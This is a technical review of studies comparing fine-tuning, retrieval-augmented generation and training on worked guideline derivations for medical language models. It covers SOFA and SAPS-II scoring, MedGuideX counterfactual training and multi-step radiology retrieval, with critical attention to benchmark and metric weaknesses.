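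Only one cardiologist wrote and graded the 40 questions, so the reversal needs confirmation. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the same process produces both the training examples and the test. The fine-tuned 70B model is first in the study's overall ranking, but that ranking gives equal weight to four kinds of test, and the model ranked first on only two, the multiple-choice questions and the text-similarity scores.

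### Scores that reward familiar wording

Text-similarity scores are a particular problem because they give low marks to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answers. In the electrocardiography study, Llama 3.1 70B with RAG came last of the seven models on every such score. Yet it tied for first on the cardiologist's complex questions, and it answered nine of ten simpler factual questions correctly and the other incompletely. The fine-tuned models had learned the style of the reference answers, because one model had written both those answers and the training pairs.

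Using a judge model reduced but did not eliminate this problem. Ahrens and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 mark answers as correct or incorrect, and an expert checked a sample of its verdicts on the fine-tuned models' answers. The expert agreed with every "correct" verdict but disagreed with nearly half of the "incorrect" ones.

Retrieval did better on the same kind of score in the comparison by Pingua and colleagues, who tested five small open models with fine-tuning, with RAG and with both. They used 75 questions and measured only how similar the answers were to reference answers. The table shows two of their 14 measures. BLEU counts matching word sequences. The other compares meanings and is designed to detect negation, so that "is safe" and "is not safe" do not count as near-identical.

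| Model | BLEU: fine-tuned | BLEU: RAG | BLEU: both | Meaning: fine-tuned | Meaning: RAG | Meaning: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.816 | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.824 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.048 | 0.123 | 0.104 | 0.857 | 0.819 | 0.841 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.859 |

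RAG had a higher BLEU score than fine-tuning for all five models, and for Llama it was better on all 14 measures. But the document store was the training data, which came from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers. If a test question resembles one in the store, the search can return an answer already written in the reference style, and a model that copies it will get a high BLEU score. For Gemma and Qwen, the meaning scores were slightly higher with fine-tuning than with RAG, but neither difference was statistically significant.

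The paper also overstates the case for RAG in places. It counts a significant difference in Gemma's sentence similarity as a win for RAG, even though fine-tuning scored higher (0.802 versus 0.760).

The fine-tuning may have been poor. Pingua and colleagues trained the models for only one pass through the data, and after training on MedQuAD, Mistral and Qwen had higher perplexity on that material, meaning they were worse at predicting its text. The researchers did not include the unchanged models in the comparison of answers, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning improved the answers, made them worse or had no effect. No clinician graded the answers.

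### Combining the two methods

In the postoperative study, the model combining fine-tuning and RAG got 116 of the 120 queries right, six more than RAG alone. The reported odds ratio implies that it got every query right that RAG alone did. But the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Prabha and colleagues looked only at the 93 queries on which all the graders agreed, fine-tuning scored 95.7%, RAG 94.6% and the combination 97.8%, and the differences were again not significant.

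Other comparisons found less benefit from adding fine-tuning to retrieval. In the MedQuAD comparison, only Phi-3.5 Mini clearly gained, and on just four of the 14 measures. On the news questions of Ovadia and colleagues, the addition made all three models worse. Mistral 7B, for example, fell from 87.5% to 83.0% even when the training text included paraphrases. Fine-tuning can overwrite abilities a model already has, perhaps including the ability to use a passage in its prompt.

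A systematic review by Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, gives a more favourable picture of combined systems. It covers 35 studies published between 2024 and 2026, of which 17 used RAG, seven used fine-tuning and 11 used hybrid systems, and reports that hybrids generally did best on complex tasks. One system for recognising strokes from emergency notes classified 99.0% of cases correctly at its own hospital, and 95.5% and 79.1% in two outside groups of patients. Another, which diagnosed a bone disease of the jaw from X-rays, was right in 96.0% of cases, compared with 88.4% for junior surgeons and 99.6% for senior ones.

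These results do not show that adding fine-tuning to retrieval caused the improvement. The review's hybrid category also includes systems that use structured prompts, other software tools or medical images. For example, one liver-cancer assistant combined image analysis, guideline retrieval and a prompt that led the model through three reasoning steps. The average score experts gave its treatment plans for reasonableness rose from 4.2 to 6.5, but any of the three additions could account for the increase.

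Developers also used the methods for different tasks. They mostly fine-tuned models for narrow classification, such as detecting cancer from DNA fragments in the blood or finding new strokes in radiology reports. They used RAG mainly for questions about guidelines and medical literature. The review recommends matching each method to these tasks. That is sensible, but a high score for fine-tuning on blood samples doesn't show how well a fine-tuned model would answer guideline questions. Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

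RAG had its strongest results on questions closely tied to one document. Retrieval from a European guideline on acute coronary syndrome raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. (All four percentages are multiples of 1/38, so the test may have had only 38 questions.) However, the review concludes from a study in radiation oncology that reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, gain little from retrieval. The difference may again be due to what the models already knew about each subject.

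Retrieval lowered accuracy in some studies. On 2,000 cases based on hospital records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate without it. In a test on sleep medicine, retrieval lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 7.1%, but raised it by 6.1% after the developers split the source text by its table of contents and added a keyword search. A comparison with fine-tuning can therefore depend on how well the researchers built the retrieval system, just as the MedQuAD comparison depends on how well they trained the models.

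### How many steps the questions needed

Ovadia and colleagues deliberately avoided multi-step questions. MedQuAD mostly covers the symptoms, causes and treatment of diseases, and most postoperative queries are requests for standard advice that applies to many patients. The cardiologist's 40 questions are harder, but they concern relationships between facts, not what to do for a particular patient.

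Licensing-exam questions often require several steps, but those steps don't follow a known guideline. MedGUIDE comes closest to testing multi-step guideline questions, since its answers depend on the path through a decision tree. But Lu and colleagues note that it checks only the final choice from a list of options, so a model can get credit despite faulty reasoning. They contrast it with MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases that also scores the decision path. The training in MedGUIDE also used only raw text.

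The finding that fine-tuning and RAG perform about equally well therefore applies to fairly simple questions, where both methods can supply the same missing fact. It would not extend to multi-step questions if the main problem there is applying the rule.

### Answers, raw text and derivations

These studies fine-tuned models on raw text, short answers or general medical material. None trained a model on derivations, meaning worked examples that show each step of applying a guideline.

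The difference is visible in what training rewards. Let *x* be a question about a patient and *a* the correct action. Fine-tuning on answers alone adjusts the weights to reduce

−log P(*a* | *x*),

which is small when the model gives the correct action a high probability. Nothing in this quantity depends on how the model reached the action. Now let the training example also contain the steps *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. The quantity becomes

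−log P(*s*₁ | *x*) − log P(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) − … − log P(*a* | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ).

Each step has its own term, so a mistake in choosing the branch adds to the total even if the final answer happens to be right. The model also learns to write down intermediate results, which it can use in later steps.

In the invented rule about drug A, the dose is 2 mg per kg, halved for patients with an eGFR below 30. Suppose two patients meet the rule's other conditions, one weighing 60 kg with healthy kidneys and the other weighing 120 kg with an eGFR of 26. Both should get 120 mg a day. If the training examples contain only the dose, the two patients have the same answer, and nothing shows that the exception applies to only one of them. With enough varied patients, a model might still work out the rule, since only the correct rule would fit every dose. But a few hundred examples, spread over many recommendations,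 may not rule out shortcuts, such as associating a drug with a typical dose. Including the derivation in the examples would show that the exception applies only to the second patient.

Continued pretraining doesn't even include a patient case, so it gives the model no practice in applying the rule. Ovadia and colleagues argue that supervised training on instructions can improve a model's reasoning but does not necessarily teach it new facts. Training on derivations could do both to some extent, because each example states part of the guideline and applies it.

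Fine-tuning's poor results on MedGUIDE and on the cardiologist's complex questions are therefore weak evidence about training on derivations. MedGuideX and a study from Heidelberg tested that kind of training directly.

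## Training on worked guideline derivations

When a guideline's rules are exact, a program can write thousands of derivations, which doctors could not do by hand. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, generated derivations this way from three sets of intensive care rules. They fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 examples and compared it with models that were not fine-tuned but had the rules in their prompts.

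### The SOFA, Sepsis-3 and SAPS-II rules

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. Each of six organ systems gets 0 to 4 points for its worst values over 24 hours, and the score is their sum. For example, a patient who passes less than 500 ml of urine in a day gets 3 points for the kidneys, and one who passes less than 200 ml gets 4. Staniek and colleagues give no points to an organ system without measurements, a convention that *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* also follows.

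Sepsis-3 is the 2016 definition of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A patient meets the definition when doctors suspect an infection and the SOFA total rises by at least two points:

sepsis = (suspected infection) and (SOFA on day 2 − SOFA on day 1 ≥ 2).

The definition uses a rise because, as *The SOFA score* explains, people with chronic organ disease can have points before any infection starts.

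One of the Heidelberg group's training examples describes a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection. The table shows his worst values and points for each day.

| Organ system | Day 1 | Points | Day 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (coma scale) | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Circulation (mean blood pressure, mmHg) | 55 | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Lungs (oxygen ratio) | 200 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per µl) | 310 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
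| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dl) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kidneys (urine, ml) | 1,095 | 0 | 150 | 4 |
| Total | | 5 | | 9 |

His total rises by four, entirely because of the fall in urine output, so he meets the definition.

The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS-II) estimates the chance that a patient will die in hospital. It gives points for age and 12 measurements, along with the type of admission and certain chronic diseases. A formula then converts the total *S* into a probability:

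logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 · *S* + 0.9971 · ln(*S* + 1)

P(death) = e^logit / (1 + e^logit).

In one example, a 70-year-old woman gets 15 points for her age, 5 for low blood pressure, 6 for her oxygen ratio and 11 for low urine output. Her total is 37, which gives a logit of −1.409 and a probability of about 20%.

### From hospital records to training examples

The patient data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Each training example starts with a long list of timed measurements from one day, followed by a question such as whether the patient will have sepsis tomorrow. The answer is a derivation written in template sentences. A program computes every value from the record and inserts it into the template, so each step is guaranteed to follow the rule.

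The examples never state the rules, so a model has to learn from many patients that 150 ml of urine means 4 points and 1,095 ml means none. Staniek and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on these examples for 60 hours on one GPU, then tested the model on patients who were not in the training data.

The untrained models had the scoring rules and one worked example in the prompt, so they effectively had perfect retrieval. The fine-tuned model had to rely on what it had learned.

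The main measure is derivation correctness, the share of steps that follow from the model's own previous step under the guideline's rule. If a model misreads the man's urine output on day 1 as 150 ml and gives him 4 kidney points, the scoring step counts as correct because it follows from the misread value. A separate measure, value correctness, compares each number with the patient's true value. The table shows derivation correctness for the first day's scores.

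| Step | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA kidney points | 0.537 | 0.730 | 0.829 | 1.000 |
| SOFA total | 0.543 | 0.893 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| SAPS-II heart rate points | 0.322 | 0.548 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| SAPS-II total | 0.532 | 0.322 | 0.222 | 1.000 |
| SAPS-II logit | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| SAPS-II probability | 0.301 | 0.859 | 0.947 | 1.000 |

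The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on every step. Medical pretraining did not have the same effect. Me-LLaMA 8B, which had seen texts about these guidelines in training, scored 0.597 on the SAPS-II total.

The larger untrained models did worse than Llama 8B on the SAPS-II total, which is surprising because this step only requires adding up points the model has already written. The prompt may partly explain this. Models had to answer only in the format of the example, which gives the total straight after the list of points, so a model that would normally add in stages had no room to do so. The order is different for value correctness, where Llama 70B and Qwen each found the true SAPS-II total for 13.6% of patients, Llama 8B for 7.7% and the fine-tuned model for 99.3%.

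The untrained models made many of their errors before they had to apply any rule. To score the kidneys, a model has to add up every urine measurement in the day's list. Qwen got this sum right for 28.1% of patients and the fine-tuned model for 96.6%. For the lowest mean blood pressure, which has to be calculated from the upper and lower readings, the figures were 31.6% and 99.3%. Guideline text in the prompt doesn't help much with finding and combining numbers in a long record.

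Some errors involved the rule itself. Staniek and colleagues also gave the sepsis prompt to HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning. For one patient, its output listed a current SOFA total of 4 and a possible future total of 6, and described this as a one-point increase. The output stated that sepsis requires a two-point increase, but still diagnosed sepsis because the suspected infection "overrides this requirement".

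The model could have achieved its perfect score on the SAPS-II logit by memorising the right value for each total, because the logit depends only on the total, which is a whole number. This weakens the score as evidence that the model learned a non-linear calculation from examples, which is how Staniek and colleagues interpret it. Memorised values would not help with a new formula.

The SAPS-II prompt also contained an error. Its age rule gives 16 points to patients aged 70 to 74, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old 15. The rule has no entry for ages 75 to 79. The untrained models scored between 0.094 and 0.200 on the age step, probably in large part because of this contradiction, which left them without the correct rule for at least that step.

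### Exceptions to the rules

Staniek and colleagues then added exceptions for illnesses and treatments that change an organ's score. Lymphoma, for example, sets the clotting score to 4, and treatment that replaces kidney function, such as dialysis, sets the kidney score to 4. If the 75-year-old man had lymphoma and chronic liver disease and was on dialysis, his total would be 15 on both days. The fall in urine output would not raise his kidney score, which would already be at the maximum, so he would no longer meet the definition of sepsis.

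After training on derivations with these exceptions, the model scored 0.998 for derivation correctness on the kidney step. Qwen fell from 0.829 without exceptions to 0.444 with them, and the untrained Llama 8B fell from 0.537 to 0.153. The untrained models never received the exceptions as written rules and had to infer them from diagnosis codes in a single worked example, so this was not a fair test of having the rule in the prompt.

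Staniek and colleagues also tested invented exceptions in which certain diagnosis codes raise an organ's score to the maximum. Some codes appeared only in the test. For example, the model was trained on kidney codes N18.9 and N28 and was then tested on N19. Derivation correctness stayed at 1.000, which they take as evidence that the model learned the pattern instead of memorising codes.

The researchers report only the SOFA totals for this test, which are not detailed enough to support that conclusion. If they graded these totals as in the main test, by checking them against the organ scores the model had written, a perfect result shows that the model added correctly but not that it applied the exception. The unseen codes also closely resemble the trained ones, so success would not show that the model could handle an unfamiliar kind of exception.

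### Forecasting the next day's values

To predict sepsis, a model has to forecast the next day's measurements before it can score them. The fine-tuned model's derivation correctness for the next day's SOFA total was still 1.000, but the total matched the patient's true score only 20.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the current day. The model applied the rules correctly to wrong forecasts. For instance, its value for total urine output was right for 96.6% of patients on the current day and 13.3% on the next.

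The final sepsis predictions were therefore weak. Staniek and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. The fine-tuned model scored 0.254, and adding a separate forecasting model raised this to 0.309. XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, reached 0.332 without writing derivations.

A version of the combined system trained only to output the sepsis label scored 0.277. This is the study's only comparison between training on derivations and training on answers alone, and poor forecasts limited both versions. It remains unknown whether training on answers alone would have taught the model the current day's scores.

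### Guidelines as programs

SOFA and SAPS-II consist of numerical thresholds, but most guidelines do not. MedGuideX, the model that Shen and colleagues trained, covers a wider range of guidelines. GPT-5.4 extracted 4,750 possible recommendations from the guideline documents and turned the usable ones into decision trees. A converter then turned the trees into the 2,793 programs mentioned earlier, each of which computes one recommendation's function Y = f(X).

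Each of the 4,963 factual questions asks for the correct action for an invented patient, and GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations by following the path the program took. The training prompts also include the program, so the model is trained to apply a rule it can see, without having to memorise it.

A program can run correctly and still misrepresent the guideline. One recommendation on collecting urine from children calls for a catheter when a clean sample is not reliably available. The program did not give that exception priority, so it could return both the catheter and the clean sample. When Shen and colleagues applied the exception properly, the correct answer changed for four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. They found this error in a targeted check, so the overall error rate is unknown.

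### Counterfactual questions

Another 5,028 questions are counterfactual, meaning that they ask what the guideline would have recommended if one fact about the patient had been different. The question hides another fact, which the model has to infer from the original recommendation. If X_obs stands for the facts that stay the same, X_hid for the hidden fact, and x and x′ for the original and changed values, then

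Y_original = f(X_obs, X_hid, x)

Y_counterfactual = f(X_obs, X_hid, x′).

For example, under the invented rule for drug A, the 71-year-old woman, who weighs 60 kg and has had symptoms for three weeks, should receive 60 mg a day. The question leaves out her eGFR and asks what the dose would be if she weighed 80 kg.

1. **Abduction.** The full dose for 60 kg is 120 mg. Her dose is half that, so her eGFR must be below 30.
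2. **Intervention.** Change her weight to 80 kg and keep everything else the same, including the low eGFR.
3. **Prediction.** Two times 80 is 160, and half of that is 80 mg a day.

A model that skips the first step will probably answer 160 mg.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested the same three steps on short computer programs. Hiding a value reduced the accuracy of models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet by 25% to 40%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's reasoning made small Qwen models better at programs like those in training but worse at unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both. These results support using reinforcement learning after SFT, as MedGuideX does.

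In 1,123 of the 4,623 medical questions whose hidden fact had only two possible values, both values were consistent with the original recommendation, so the hidden fact could not be inferred. The final answer was the same either way, but the training explanations still gave one value as the correct inference, so SFT taught the model to state something about the patient that the question did not establish.

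### How much each part of the training added

Shen and colleagues tested 15 training schedules on Qwen3.5 9B. The table gives the percentage-point gain over the original model on published case reports (MedCaseReasoning) and exam questions (MedQA). "Mixed" means equal numbers of factual and counterfactual questions.

| Training | Case reports | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed SFT only | +2.1 | +3.1 |
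| Factual reinforcement learning only | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Mixed SFT, then counterfactual reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| Mixed SFT, then factual reinforcement learning (MedGuideX) | +8.7 | +6.9 |

Imitating worked derivations contributed the smaller part of the improvement. On the case reports, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain, although it rewarded only the final action and the format. Counterfactual questions helped most when mixed with factual ones during supervised fine-tuning. Training on one kind and then the other left the model worse than the original on the case reports.

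Most of the gain did not depend on running the programs. In a control called Direct QA, GPT-5.4 read the guideline text and wrote the answers and explanations without running a program. The questions, amount of training and schedule were the same. Training on these answers raised scores by 6.5 points on the case reports and 5.6 on the exam questions, and running the programs added another 2.2 and 1.3. Executable supervision did better than Direct QA under all 15 schedules on both tests, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance.

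### Comparison with retrieval and raw guideline text

The same study compared MedGuideX with other ways of using guidelines. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3.5 9B on the case reports, the exam questions and two tests based on hospital records.

| Method | Average accuracy, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 53.29 | |
| Retrieval from guidelines | 54.12 | +0.8 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 54.09 | +0.8 |
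| Decision tree built and run for each question | 40.20 | −13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on raw guideline text | 48.45 | −4.8 |
| MedGuideX | 58.85 | +5.6 |

The retrieval result is weak evidence of what a good search could achieve. The system matched keywords, took the three best chunks and cut each to 700 characters, roughly a hundred words. A chunk could run to about 4,500 words, so the model usually received only its opening. Even so, on one of the four tests, which asks for an emergency department diagnosis, the smaller 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with this retrieval (26.3%) than after MedGuideX training (25.9%).

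The tests also aren't well suited to measuring retrieval from guidelines. Three of the four require a diagnosis, and the fourth consists of general exam questions. One of the diagnostic tests includes only patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, pancreatitis or diverticulitis. A guideline on treating pancreatitis may be little help to a model that hasn't yet diagnosed the disease. The gains for MedGuideX suggest that training on guideline rules improved clinical reasoning more broadly, but they don't show how well the model follows guidelines.

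Raw guideline text probably did harm because it gives no practice in applying a rule. The form of the text may matter too. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), continued pretraining on synthetic text generated from Brazilian guidelines raised a 14-billion-parameter model to 69.6% and 66.3% on two sets of Brazilian healthcare questions, close to GPT-4.1's scores. Those questions were much closer to the model's training material than MedGuideX's diagnostic tests were to its own.

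### New guidelines with the passage supplied

A further test addresses more directly whether retrieval alone is enough. Shen and colleagues used guidelines that were not in the training data and gave every model oracle context, meaning the relevant passage and all the necessary patient facts.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 100 cases and two altered versions of each. One version changes a fact without changing the recommended action, while the other changes the action. The table gives the percentage correct.

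| Measure | Qwen3.5 9B | Direct QA | MedGuideX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, all 300 cases | 58.7 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Action, original cases | 66.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Action, altered cases with the same answer | 61.0 | 67.0 | 70.0 |
| Action, altered cases with a new answer | 49.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| Both the original and the new answer | 35.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| Written path, judged by GPT-5.4 mini | 51.8 | 55.3 | 58.9 |
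| Written path, judged by GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |

The original model chose the wrong action in 41.3% of cases despite having the passage. MedGuideX training closed about 23% of that shortfall, calculated with the formula used for the Google benchmark. Since the guidelines were new to the model, it must have become better at applying rules it is given. The improvement was largest when a changed fact should have led to a different action.

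The written paths were less accurate than the actions. To get credit, an answer had to identify the decisive facts, apply the rule and any exception, and reach the correct action. MedGuideX scored 8 to 9 points lower on this measure than on the action alone, so some of its correct recommendations had a missing or faulty justification. Training did not clearly narrow the gap.

GPT-6.1 Sol also produced the answers used as correct, and the researchers did not check them all against a clinician's judgement. A medical expert reviewed 50 of the model's verdicts on written paths and agreed with 47, but that doesn't validate the action labels. The 4-point lead over Direct QA amounts to 12 answers, and answers about three versions of the same case are not independent, so part of the lead could be due to chance. The 29-answer lead over the original model is harder to attribute to chance.

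### Better paths with worse answers

Training on decision paths can also make answers worse than training on answers alone. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) compared the two in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, using Qwen3 14B on MedGUIDE, the cancer benchmark described earlier. The path score in the table measures how well the model's written path follows the guideline.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Path score |
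|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| SFT on answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| SFT on answers, then reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| SFT on answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| SFT on answers and paths, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding paths to the training examples raised the path score by 18 points but lowered answer accuracy by 14. Bhatt and Zitnik offer two explanations. A valid path may end in a test or an eligibility criterion instead of the answer to the question. Several paths may also be valid for the same patient, and training on just one discourages the others.

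Neither problem affects the Heidelberg derivations, where a program calculates the answer as the last step and each score has one correct calculation. Most guidelines are less clear-cut, so near-perfect results on SOFA don't guarantee that training on derivations will improve answers on other guidelines.

The researchers' own method, GUIDER, compares the model's path with several plausible paths and gives a bonus for agreement only when the answer is correct. This raised both scores. MedGuideX lost 2.7 points on average when Shen and colleagues combined its answer reward with a reward for reasoning consistent with the guideline. The model could receive the reasoning reward even when its answer was wrong, which may be why it did not help.

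GUIDER measures agreement by counting shared words, so it can miss a correct step that is worded differently. Its training questions also came from the same benchmark as its main test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on MedGUIDE (70.0) but higher on RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions (2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.9).

### Calculators and larger models

A calculator can apply SOFA or SAPS-II exactly, without this training. Open-source code for Sepsis-3 already exists, as in *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb*. Staniek and colleagues reply that they don't mean to replace a calculator. They have in mind a model that learns from a doctor who corrects its answers for unwritten local exceptions.

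Their experiments don't yet support that use. The experiments included no real corrections from doctors, and every exception tested was a fixed rule that a programmer could have added to a calculator. The argument for training is stronger with MedGuideX because it takes cases in ordinary prose. Systems that run guideline rules as code at answer time need structured facts, which a model or a person still has to extract.

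The effect of format is also hard to rule out. The Heidelberg grading program checks for particular phrases, and the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples in the expected format. When the researchers supplied a correct derivation up to the step under test, Qwen's derivation correctness for the next day's SOFA total rose from 0.849 to 0.998. But its score for the kidney step did not improve (0.800 without this help and 0.773 with it), so earlier mistakes and untidy formatting cannot explain all of its errors.

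A stronger model may not need training on derivations. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, on 1,100 questions that require calculating a clinical score from a patient description. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5% when the prompt included the score's definition. The best published result from a model trained for the task was 74.0%, though on a different version of the questions.

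GPT-5.2 then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong when given the definition and extra guidance. If GPT-5.2 could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V solved, its accuracy would be at least 94.7%. Both models could run code, which helps with arithmetic. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) notes that models in the original benchmark study often failed even with the right calculator, because they made errors in extraction, choice of rule and arithmetic. Those models were older, and the original benchmark contained faulty answers.

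Neither derivation study shows that a frontier model would benefit from the same training. The Heidelberg group could not test commercial models because of MIMIC-III's data policy. MedGuideX was trained at 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the larger version averaged 58.85% on the four main tests, compared with 65.30% for GPT-5.0, a 2025 model. Two physicians usually preferred MedGuideX's explanations to GPT-5.0's, but the researchers had deliberately selected cases in which MedGuideX's explanations looked better.

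The results matter most to hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company and have to run a small model themselves. These hospitals have a reason to consider training the model. In the test on new guidelines, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model chose the wrong action in about two cases out of five, even with the right passage and every necessary fact.

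## Repeated retrieval and rules run as code

Training made small models better at applying guidelines, but developers can also leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. The system can search several times instead of once, or it can use ordinary program code instead of the model to apply the guideline's rules.

### How far retrieved text can shorten reasoning

A language model runs through its whole stack of layers once for each word-piece it writes, which fixes the number of calculations it can do in sequence before writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that this fixed depth limits which problems a model can solve in one pass. Writing out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, extends the limit because the model can use each written result in the next calculation.

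Liu, Lin and Liu (2024), in *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?*, asked whether retrieved text also extends the limit. They picture reasoning as a tree of calculations, in which each layer uses results from the layer below. If a document contains one of those results, the model can copy it instead of calculating it, and can skip any lower calculations needed only for that result. In their illustration, three documents reduce a tree of four layers to two.

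The savings usually stop before they spread through the whole tree. For the tree shapes that Liu and colleagues considered, spreading that far would require documents to supply at least 70% of the intermediate results. Most documents explain basic concepts, which belong near the bottom of the tree. Retrieval therefore typically lets a model that could solve problems of depth *l* solve problems of depth *l* + *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends on how useful the documents are.

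The argument assumes that reading a result is cheaper than working it out. If a calculation takes *l* layers, extracting its result from a document takes λ*l* layers, with λ below 1. Separating relevant text from irrelevant text may take another *t* layers, so retrieval saves effort only if

λ*l* + *t* < *l*, or *l* > *t* / (1 − λ).

With made-up values of λ = 0.5 and *t* = 4, documents save nothing on calculations of eight layers or fewer, the basic ones that documents are most likely to cover. The paper's experiments tested only the effect of irrelevant text, not how depth affects accuracy. On general factual questions, adding distracting documents to the correct one lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 67% to 53%.

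The theory suggests that better search alone cannot fully solve guideline questions, because the model still has to work out which branch of the guideline applies to the patient. Retrieving worked solutions to similar problems might help more than retrieving facts. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) takes this approach for mathematics, physics and coding.

The theory's depth limit applies to answers given in a single pass. Most current models can write out their steps first, which removes the limit, but they still make errors. To build the MEGA-CDP benchmark, Chen, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to turn guidelines into trees of yes-or-no conditions and write a patient case for each path (*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, 2026). The median path has six conditions. The tested models received the full guideline and had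 to write out the path before giving a decision. GPT-5.4 reached the right decision in 63.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75.4% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 60.9%.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B had the same accuracy as the ordinary version (63.0%), and its paths matched the guideline less closely. Some errors may be disagreements with GPT-5.2, since a model loses credit if it reads an ambiguous sentence differently than GPT-5.2 did. But Chen and colleagues found problems in fewer than 1% of sampled cases, so faulty cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

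### Searching more than once

A question that needs several facts may need several searches. In *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out how the number of searches depends on what the model already knows. They treat knowledge as a network of *n* items joined by facts. Answering a question means finding a chain of facts from one item to another. The model knows some of these facts from training. Each search starts from one item and returns a random fact that joins it to another.

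If the known links join a large part of the network into one connected piece, the expected number of searches does not grow with the size of the network. If they form only small, separate clusters, the number grows at least in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of items, even when the chain is short. For a million items, √*n* is a thousand. Training and retrieval would then complement each other, because a model that knows more of a subject needs fewer searches. However, real searches are not random, and following a guideline also requires testing conditions, which the network does not represent.

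Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested repeated retrieval on 25 models. They used 104 multiple-choice questions and an online radiology reference, Radiopaedia, instead of guidelines. Their system works as follows:

1. Mistral Large condenses the question into clinical keywords.
2. A supervisor program, run by GPT-4o-mini, plans one section of a report for each answer option. For a mass in the heart's left atrium, for example, the options are three kinds of tumour and a blood clot.
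3. For each option, a research module searches first for the option's name and then for the name combined with the patient's findings. If the results are poor, it tries simpler terms or synonyms, up to four attempts in all.
4. The module summarises the evidence for and against the option, with citations.
5. The supervisor joins the sections into a report, and the model under test reads it and chooses an answer.

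Average accuracy across the 25 models was 67% unaided, 69% with conventional RAG and 75% with the multi-step system. Four models with clinical fine-tuning averaged 67%, 67% and 75% under the same conditions. Their gain from multi-step retrieval was statistically significant for the group but not for any one model. On a second set of 65 board-exam questions, the gain was not significant even for the group.

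The study tested four clinically fine-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, along with general models of matching sizes from both. With multi-step retrieval, the fine-tuned models gained 36 correct answers out of 416 and the general models gained 37, so the fine-tuned group's lead barely changed, from 17 answers to 16. Fine-tuning and retrieval therefore seem to have added separate benefits. Clinical training didn't make retrieval unnecessary or make the models better at using retrieved evidence. The fine-tuned models had broad medical training, so the result may not hold for models trained on guideline derivations.

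GPT-4o-mini searched and wrote the reports for every model, so the study measures how well a model uses another model's research. Some of the gain for weaker models may come from GPT-4o-mini's own reasoning. A radiologist who read the same reports improved from 51% to 68%, so the reports contained useful evidence. Very large models gained little. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%, and o3 rose from 86% to 88%.

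Search quality still mattered. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant, with nothing incorrect or off-topic, for only 48 of the 104 questions. Average accuracy on those 48 rose from 68% to 81%, roughly three-quarters of the overall gain. The design also relies on the answer options to divide up the search, but a doctor asking what to do for a patient doesn't supply options.

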